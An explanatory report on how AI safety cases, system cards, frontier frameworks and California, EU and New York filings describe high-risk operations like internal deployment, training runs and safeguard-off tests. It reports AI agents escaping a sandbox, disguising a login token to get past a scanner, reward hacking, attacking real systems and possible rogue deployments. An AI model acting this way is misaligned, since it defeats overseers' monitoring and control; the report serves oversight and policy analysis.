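# Do AI safety cases, system cards and regulatory filings describe the high-risk operations they cover?

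## The documents and what completeness means

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish some documents about the safety of those models and send others to public authorities. Training runs, internal tests and staff use of unreleased models take place inside the company, so outsiders usually learn of them only from what the company writes. An accurate document can still leave out the activity that carried the most risk. To judge whether it does, a reader first has to know what each kind of document is for.

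### Six kinds of document

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four parts: objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). In its example, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. The scope covers who can use the model (anyone with a free online account) and how an AI assistant watches for misuse. It also allows for a set amount of later improvement in the model, beyond which the developer has to write a new case. The argument applies only within *operating limits* like these, which specify the system's tools, network access, scale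 and safeguards.

A *system card*, which some developers call a model card, is a report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The format varies by company. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" with much the same content. Unlike a safety case, a system card does not have to include an argument that its findings add up to an acceptable risk.

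A *frontier AI framework*, also called a "safety framework" or "frontier safety policy", is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and manages severe risks across all its models. For example, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the evaluation group METR drafted for a hypothetical developer, covers monitoring methods, outside assessors and the division of responsibility among managers. Frameworks are meant to be general, so details of a particular training run belong in the documents about individual models.

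Lawmakers and regulators have since created official versions of the report on a single model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a *transparency report* when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report is product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report.

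The European counterpart is the *Model Report*, which developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. AI Frontiers, in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, likens it to a model card, though the Model Report covers its subject in more depth. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, the AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The developer must describe how it has used the model so far, including any use to build, oversee or evaluate other models.

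A *periodic risk report* is issued on a regular schedule, whether or not a model is being released. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The EU code has a looser equivalent: developers update the Model Report every six months for their most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

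The developer writes all six documents. They differ in readership, timing and reach.

| Document | Readers | When it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Reviewers, then a board or regulator | Before a major decision | One system in one stated use |
| System card | The public | With a release | One model or product |
| Frontier AI framework | The public; in the EU, the AI Office | Standing, with periodic review | The whole company |
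| Transparency report | The public | At or before a release | One model |
| Model Report | The EU AI Office | By the time the model reaches the EU market, then updates | One model, or several linked ones |
| Periodic risk report | A public authority | Every three or six months | Internal use across the company (California); one model (EU) |

### Where system cards and AI safety cases came from

The system card descends from the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that prospective users and policymakers could compare models on ethics, inclusion and fairness as well as accuracy. Model cards were meant to be short, a page or two according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in the proposal, including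 metrics, training data and ethical considerations. The 2018 paper gives two worked examples, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic text.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with the next step, the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so a card about the model alone is too narrow. Cards for frontier models are now much longer than the original two pages and also report safety tests before and after release and the work of outside evaluators. But the card began as a label for a finished product, which may help explain why it can contain a lot about a model and little about what the developer did with it before release.

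*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Buhl and colleagues describe a more gradual history, in which accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people in energy, petrochemicals and transport to doubt the existing method. Under that method a company complied with a set of design rules, and critics objected that it could do so without ever assessing the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the system instead counts as unsafe until its builder makes a convincing argument that it is safe. AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a research topic the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their frameworks.

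Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older discipline of safety assurance, think that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. The case for a nuclear plant or an aircraft starts with the design and continues until decommissioning, whereas most AI versions concentrate on the decision to release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. They warn of "paper safety", the profession's term for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

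This criticism matters for completeness because a case that begins at release leaves out the training, testing and internal use that came before. Buhl and colleagues allow for cases about development decisions, such as whether to begin a training run, but their own sketch concerns a wide public release. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

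### Operations, and statements about them

A *high-risk operation* is a particular activity with a model, such as a training run, test, internal use or release, that could cause severe harm if safeguards failed. An operation is one instance, such as a test of one model version that started on a certain Monday with a live internet connection, rather than a category such as "agent evaluations".

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, often before public release. Later work tends to adapt the definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), under which only the developing organisation has access. Definitions differ on whether outsiders can also have access. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes a Meta definition that covers only models available to Meta's personnel, and another that also allows access by a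 few outside experts approved by the company. Internal deployment can last for a model's whole life or only for the weeks before launch, as appears to have happened with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The model that staff use may differ a good deal from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point to "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and to permissions that no outside customer would receive, such as permission to change the company's code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. A system card can therefore describe the public version accurately and still be a poor guide to the internal one. Stix and colleagues propose a separate system card for cleared staff and the relevant government agencies before internal deployment begins.

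Statements about operations come in two kinds. A *general statement* gives a policy or usual practice without telling the reader what the developer did in any identified operation. A *specific statement* reports what the developer did in an identified operation, so that someone can check it against records. Suppose an invented company writes in a system card:

> We monitor our agents for unsafe behaviour.

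It could have written:

> In the reinforcement-learning run of 3 to 19 March, model version K-2.3 took 1.2 million actions. An automated monitor read 92 per cent of them, and staff took a median of 40 minutes to respond to its alerts.

The first version could describe a monitor that reads every action or one that reads one in a thousand. An auditor who has the second version knows which logs to request and what to count in them. A reader can also work out that 96,000 actions went unread and ask what the model was doing in them.

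A detailed statement can still be general. "Our monitor caught 95 per cent of simulated attacks" includes a number, but a reader cannot learn from it whether the monitor was running in March. Three pages on how the company escalates alerts would also be general. A specific statement, in turn, is not evidence of good practice. The March sentence might describe a badly supervised run, but it is useful because a reader could find that out.

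### Four ways a document can fail

The invented system card could be flawed in four ways. It is *false* if it gives the share of actions the monitor read as 92 per cent but the logs show 60 per cent. It is *out of date* if the figure was right in March and the card still presents it as current, although the company has since given the model tools that the monitor cannot read. It is *too general* if it contains only the sentence about monitoring agents. It is *silent* if it omits a second run that the company held in April with the monitor switched off.

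SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Such a prohibition is most effective against specific statements, since almost any amount of monitoring makes "we monitor our agents" literally true. A checker still needs records to show that a statement is false, but a specific statement at least identifies which ones.

A reader can tell whether a document is out of date by comparing its version and date with the model now in use. This is harder for internal systems, as Kwon and Casper explain, because staff can adjust them continuously and no launch forces anyone to update the documents. The EU code lists events that should prompt an update of the Model Report, including further training, additional tools, more computing power at the time of use, and near misses. General statements often have no version or date,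 so the reader has nothing to compare.

Excessive generality is the easiest of the four faults to spot because it is visible in the text. It can also hide the fourth. Readers could take "We monitor our agents" to cover every run, including the April run. But a general statement like this allows exceptions, so the company could defend it as a description of its normal practice.

Redaction differs from silence because the reader knows that something was removed. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish, but they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the same concerns allow. A gap in a single document is not always a fault. A transparency report concerns a model's release to third parties, so a developer may properly report a purely internal use in the quarterly summary instead. Completeness is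 best judged across all of a developer's documents, allowing for who may read each one. The April run becomes a serious omission if it appears in none of them.

Even then, a reader may have no way of noticing the omission. Readers can question a false, stale or vague sentence, but an omitted operation leaves no text to question. *Coverage* is the share of listed operations that a document describes. For a system card that describes three operations, coverage is 100 per cent if the company carried out only those three and 25 per cent if it carried out twelve, but the card reads the same in both cases. The reader can count the operations in the card, but needs a list of what the company did from another source to calculate coverage.

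Public products have other sources of information, because users, researchers, journalists and competitors report what they see. Internal deployment produces no such reports. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, let alone how staff use them, and that regulators would already need some of this information to demand the right information. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

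## Listing the high-risk operations a document should cover

To calculate coverage, a reviewer needs a list of operations from outside the document under review, and should write that list before opening the document.

A case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows why a document should list the high-risk operations it needs to cover. Anthropic collects feedback on its models from contractors, who chat with them on dedicated platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people held about 133 million exchanges there between May 2025 and April 2026, and none of that traffic passed through the classifiers (automated filters) that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. According to the blog post *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report had left the platforms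 out of its scope, and a later search of the logs found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help. The headings in that report, *Risk Report* (2026), are threats such as sabotage by a model, not activities such as collecting feedback.

### Where the entries come from

Research posts are often the best source, because engineers can't explain what they learned without describing what they did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is mainly about safety lessons, but it also reveals that staff had been using an unreleased agent, that the company withdrew it after it misbehaved, and that some staff had regained access several weeks before the post appeared.

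Incident notices tend to give the versions and run lengths that routine documents omit, but they exist only where someone noticed a problem. Product pages show which permissions a public agent requests. Job advertisements are weaker evidence. A vacancy for an engineer to build training tasks for web-browsing agents suggests that the company trains such agents or plans to, but a reviewer should record it only as a lead.

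Outside evaluators sometimes see operations that have no public record. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it could cover models with no release date. But any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, and those that stayed could redact what they had shared. If a company is missing from such a report, a reviewer cannot tell whether it declined, withdrew or was never invited.

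Each entry needs a source, a date and a note of how sure the reviewer is. Most of the source material still comes from the developer, so a company that publishes little will get a short list and may look thorough if its system card covers the whole list. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic and OpenAI because they have published the most about their own failures.

The developer's own records may be no better. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for unauthorised internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a further incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

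### Eight kinds of operation

The first kind is *training runs in which the model uses tools*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in prepared settings called environments and earns rewards for success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several episodes that a reviewer could list as separate operations. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after signs of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task). In April it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month and flagged over 10 per cent of the environments for faults. In the summer it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some still awaited manual review at the end of August.

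*Dangerous-capability tests with safeguards off* need their own entries because the tested system differs from the product. Testers remove the safeguards so that refusals and filters do not hide what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it access to the live internet, and reported in August that the model had taken unauthorised actions there. Anthropic notes that developers and their partners run cyber tests many thousands of times, so one line about "cyber evaluations" in a system card may cover a great deal of testing.

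OpenAI's long-running model is the best-documented public example of *staff use of unreleased agents*. Some internal models may never reach customers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web reports that the company has no plans to ship it. A reviewer who lists operations only from product launches would miss this model.

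*Agents doing AI research on the developer's own systems* overlap with staff use, but these agents can affect the next model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing this work could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison a successor's training data. They count a model as internally deployed if it does such privileged tasks, even if outsiders can also use it. This definition suits a reviewer's list better than one based on public access, because a model on sale to the public can also run the company's experiments. For example, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

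*Tests run by contractors* divide responsibility between two organisations. All four incidents that Anthropic found came from cyber tests built by the same outside partner. They involved an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, in seven runs of 10 to 34 hours. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. This category also includes the 133 million exchanges on the human-feedback platforms, although those contractors were rating or questioning models rather than running formal tests.

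Another high-risk operation is *giving selected customers access with reduced safeguards*. Anthropic lets certain partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, partly for defensive security work, while ordinary customers use models such as Fable 5 with the safeguards in place. At the end of August, Anthropic had asked outside testers to commit to a set of precautions and was still writing the equivalent for these partners. Partners and ordinary customers therefore need separate entries.

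After *public release of agents that act on live sites and accounts*, whoever runs the agents chooses their tasks, not the developer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which classifiers block dangerous actions. When the company Prime Intellect tried Opus 4.7 on a public contest for training small language models quickly, the model posted an entry to the contest's live page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and built on an earlier entry by OpenAI's unreleased agent. A document can't list every customer's session, so it should describe the release and the permissions that came with it.

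*Later changes to a released model* can make an accurate document obsolete. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, on a simulated cyber exercise that had no solution within the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic is unsure how much to conclude from the result. A new tool or a looser filter could increase the risk by as much without a new version number.

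### Seven attributes to record

If the list only named operations, a developer could claim to cover each one just by mentioning it. The reviewer therefore records seven attributes of each operation and leaves blank any that the public sources don't cover. The table fills in these attributes from OpenAI's account of its long-running agent, which worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from other systems.

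| Attribute | What to record | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, including any saved state from partway through training | An "internal general-purpose model", with no version |
| Tools, credentials and network reach | What the model could run, log in to and connect to | A sandbox that was meant to block outside access; scattered details about tools |
| Safeguards on or off | Each safeguard, and whether it was running | A scanner for login tokens; after the pause, a monitor of whole sessions |
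| Scale and duration | Numbers of agents, users and sessions, with dates | "Limited" use, with no counts or exact dates |
| Monitoring coverage and response time | The share of actions monitored, and how soon a person or system intervened | The new monitor follows whole sessions; no share or times |
| Approval and evidence | Who allowed the operation, and on what grounds | A replay of a small set of past failures; no named person or body |
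| Stop conditions and known failures | What would end the operation, and what has already gone wrong | The monitor can pause a session for the user to decide; several failures in detail |

OpenAI openly describes how the agent spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post results publicly, and lists lesser faults that the new safeguards missed in the replay. It says much less about how much the agent was used. "Limited" use might mean ten people or a thousand, and a few minor faults in a thousand sessions would be a much lower rate than the same number in ten.

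The approval entry should record how strong the supporting evidence was, as well as what it was. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic based its judgement of how far its models could automate research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR considered the survey weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and how it framed the questions. An entry that recorded only that "management approved the deployment after an assessment" would omit both the survey and its weaknesses.

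Readers can also ask the company for details that a document leaves out. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about its July disclosure, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered. The outstanding questions included some about scale and version (which dates, models and types of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered) and network reach (which internal systems a compromised model could access).

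Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller set of disclosures under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They want developers to report how long agents work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. A reviewer could usefully add the last of these to the entry on safeguards. But most of their questions concern a developer's internal models in general, and a company could answer them by describing its usual practice. Such an answer would not supply the seven attributes, which describe a particular operation.

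### The scale of internal use

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

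A second system reads transcripts after the event. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three measures Anthropic uses for its monitoring: the share of activity covered, the delay, and the rate at which cases move up for review. The first two match the monitoring attribute in the table almost exactly, so a developer can evidently collect and publish such figures.

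These numbers show that internal use is now a large operation in its own right, but they are much less informative about any part of it. Neither Soni nor Mint breaks down the 30,000 agents by model version or permissions, and the count excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms. A blocked action might have been a serious breach or a harmless command that resembled one.

Research on internal deployment has had to work around this lack of information. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a "significant information gap" about how companies organise internal use, and treat it as a governance problem in itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that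 most existing data are capability benchmark scores, which may not reflect how companies really use the models. They instead propose measures of actual use and oversight, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

The gap matters more if internal agents could do serious harm. METR assessed whether agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that in February and March 2026 they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. This judgement is about what could happen, and it rests partly on information that outsiders cannot check.

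Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects the public even if every released product is safe, because the systems inside a company help determine which products it builds next and how fast. METR later found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had interviewed staff and seen data on unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR published. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

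### Why entries have to cover groups of actions

A workable entry covers a group of runs with the same model version, permissions and safeguards over stated dates, since nobody could write or would read a separate entry for each of a billion decisions. If one of those conditions changes, the reviewer starts a new entry. The right size for a group also depends on who will read the document and what the company may fairly keep private.

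Grouping operations under one entry hides variation among them. Suppose that 300 of Anthropic's 30,000 agents had their decisions blocked at ten times the usual rate. If all agents made equal numbers of decisions, the overall rate would rise only from one blocked decision in 47,000 to about one in 43,000, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that a small group was behaving differently. A mistake in the developer's own description can also carry over into a grouped entry. An entry for "cyber tests without internet access" would have matched the instructions given to Anthropic's models but been wrong about the seven runs that attacked real systems. Known exceptions therefore need their own entries.

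A list of operations can also lose the order of actions. OpenAI's agent once tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after spotting a login token. The agent then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. A tally of commands would include the steps without showing the plan. Anthropic's research on agents in public use had a similar limit. Anthropic could study only single actions in data from customers who connect their own software to its models. It could follow complete sessions in Claude Code, but that is just one product.

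Some risks arise between groups. Kwon and Casper note that the permissions internal systems can have make it hard to say where one system ends and the next begins. If an agent writes the environments for a later training run, separate entries for the agent and the run could both be accurate without showing that the agent shaped the run. The reviewer can reduce such omissions by recording, for each entry, which other operations use its output.

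## What laws and company policies require developers to file

A reviewer with a list of operations can see which ones a document leaves out, but an omission breaks a rule only if a law, code or company policy required the developer to describe that operation. Whether it did often depends on a few words in the rule. General statements are enough if a law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a risk, but the developer has to report at least some facts if the law requires an account of how it has used a model.

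The three American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to describe their approach and summarize their own risk assessments. Developers have to describe an individual event only after something has gone badly wrong. The EU code calls for more detail on tests, model versions and uses.

### California: the framework and the transparency report

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties discussed here apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

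Almost every duty depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
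- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so the definition can include a dangerous training run. The documents the law requires cover less than the definition does.

A large developer's frontier AI framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and incident response. Two of the ten mention internal use. The developer must explain how it reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight systems. A company could cover both subjects without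 naming any model, which is to be expected in a standing document.

The law requires a large developer to comply with whatever framework it publishes, so developers may keep their frameworks general to limit their legal exposure. If a company promised that a monitor would read every action of every internal agent, one unmonitored run would break the promise and therefore the law. A promise of "monitoring appropriate to the risk" would be much harder to break.

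The transparency report covers one model and could be more specific. A developer must produce one when it "deploys" a model, which means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model or combine it with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. Staff use and most contractor testing therefore do not require a report.

A large developer's summary of its risk assessments must also cover the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps the developer took to fulfil the framework for that model. The last requirement comes closest to making developers describe particular operations. But the law sets no minimum length or content for the summary, so a company could describe its steps in one sentence.

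The report must also state any "generally applicable" restrictions on how people may use the model. That wording leaves out special arrangements, such as the terms on which Anthropic lets certain partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Anthropic would have to file a separate report on the partners' version only if that version counted as substantially modified, and each developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts.

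### California: internal use

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another schedule if they inform the office in writing. This summary is the state's only regular filing about models that the public cannot use.

The law does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a training run in which the model uses tools would count. It also does not list what a summary must contain. Developers have to summarize their assessments rather than each use, so a company running 30,000 agents could assess them all together and send one summary, with no breakdown by model version or permissions.

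A developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes. It has to make some, because its framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use and it must follow that framework. But it largely decides how often to assess those risks and in how much detail.

An earlier version of the bill included a provision on publishing assessments of internal use, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which examines the bill as it stood that August. The enacted law instead has developers submit the summaries to the state in confidence and exempts them from public-records requests. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of risk assessments for internally used models among the late amendments. That may be why the final text refers to "any assessment" without prescribing one.

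The ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers what large developers say about complying with their frameworks. It does not require them to mention an operation, so a company that wrote nothing about monitoring would be harder to accuse of breaking it than one that wrote "we monitor all our internal agents" while knowing that the monitor was off during a run.

### California: critical safety incidents

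An incident report is the one Californian document that must describe a particular event. The law recognises four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
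4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The first three categories require actual harm. The State Assembly's analysis confirms that amendments narrowed some categories in this way. A second definition, in the law's whistleblower protections, also covers thefts of model weights that damage only property. The duty to report uses the narrower definition.

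An intrusion into another company's network is not reportable by itself. In seven test runs, Anthropic's models attacked real systems. Those attacks would be reportable only if they had caused injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, or if a model had deceived Anthropic to get round its controls.

OpenAI's long-running agent comes closer to the fourth category. It split a login token into two disguised pieces to get past a scanner, which arguably amounts to deceiving its developer to subvert a control. This apparently did not happen in a test designed to elicit deception. The duty to report would then depend on whether the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI would be the first to judge that, and outsiders could dispute its judgment only if they knew about the event.

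A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer could complete the form without giving the model version, the tools the model had or the safeguards that were running.

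### The EU code: what goes into a Model Report

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that do not sign the EU code may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. CSET explains that the code's safety chapter puts four duties from the Act into practice: evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping models secure. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

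As in California, signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) write a standing framework, in which a "high-level description" of their processes is enough. The Code requires more of the Model Report, which must describe how the developer has used the model, including for work on other models. This requirement therefore covers agents that do AI research.

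The report must also describe the versions on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ. The code's glossary treats copies with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards as versions of one model, even if they have no safeguards. A partner edition without cyber filters and a "helpful-only" copy for staff therefore both belong in the report, but SB 53 might not require developers to mention either specifically.

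The code does not require a description of use to include the number of agents, the dates or the permissions. A developer could argue that "Staff use the model for coding and research" describes how the company has used the model, though that sentence would be true of almost any internal deployment.

Model evaluations are the subject of the code's most specific requirements. The developer must provide:

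- all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks;
- an account of how it ran and scored the evaluations, what the tasks were, and how it drew out the model's full abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- any record of a model working through a task that materially informs the understanding of a risk;
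- a description of the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had.

The developer cannot pick flattering samples because they are chosen at random, but five samples would still miss most rare events. If one run in 10,000 attacked a real system, five random samples would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including such a run. A developer that knew about the run would have to add it as a record that informs the understanding of a risk, but Anthropic found some of its incidents only months later, when it searched old transcripts. A Model Report written before that search could have followed the code and still omitted them.

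The code is much less specific about training. The report needs only a high-level account of how the developer built the model, including its training method and data. A company could probably satisfy this without mentioning that one run had live internet access, or that the company discarded several days of training after signs of reward hacking.

The developer must also justify in detail its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and explain how it decided to proceed. It must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which resemble the operating limits in a safety case. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe partly because internal agents cannot start training runs, and lists a change in that permission as a condition. It would then have a reason to update the report if it later granted the permission. It might not update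 the report if it had listed only vague conditions, such as "a significant increase in risk".

Some of the material most useful to outside readers stays with the developer. Signatories must keep records of the key decisions in their risk management and provide them if the AI Office asks. When they review their frameworks, they must also record any instances of non-adherence and the reasons. The rule on sending frameworks to the AI Office covers only the framework and its updates, not this record. Signatories have to publish a Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the published version may be only a summary.

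The largest gap concerns models that never go on sale. A developer must file a Model Report when it places a model on the EU market, so an internal model with no planned release does not need its own report, even if it is the company's most capable model. It may appear indirectly in another model's report, because developers must outline how they will use other AI systems to improve the reported model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ from it. Both outlines can be high-level.

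### The EU code: deadlines, updates and incidents

A developer may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days after the model reaches the market if the developer provides an interim report straight away and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the justification for proceeding and any information about material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the evaluation results.

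After that, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. These grounds include further training, a near miss, changes in how people use the model, a listed condition being met, and new evidence that the developer's tests predicted real behaviour poorly. None of these automatically requires an update, because the developer must first judge whether its justification still holds.

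If the developer deliberately changes a model and releases the change, it must finish any update that the change requires before the release. For other changes, including purely internal ones, it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of its own approvers signing the document off, so a slow internal review would delay the start of the five days. The six-monthly updates limit this delay only for the developer's most capable models on the market.

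Incident deadlines are stricter and depend on the harm. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

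The initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of its role and the company's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include a root-cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. This would give a reviewer far more to check than the short and plain statement California requires.

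The two regimes also differ on which events count as incidents. An AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems without hurting anyone could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but probably not as a critical safety incident in California. If an agent deceived its developer to disable a monitor, and so revealed a much greater catastrophic risk, California would require a report even if no harm followed. Under the EU code, the same event might be only a near miss, which can require an update to the Model Report but isn't subject to the incident deadlines.

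### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act reuses most of California's text, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the contents of the transparency report and the four kinds of incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. A New York framework might therefore have to explain which monitors a company uses and who responds to alerts. It would still describe usual practice, so a reader could not learn from it whether the monitors were on during a particular run.

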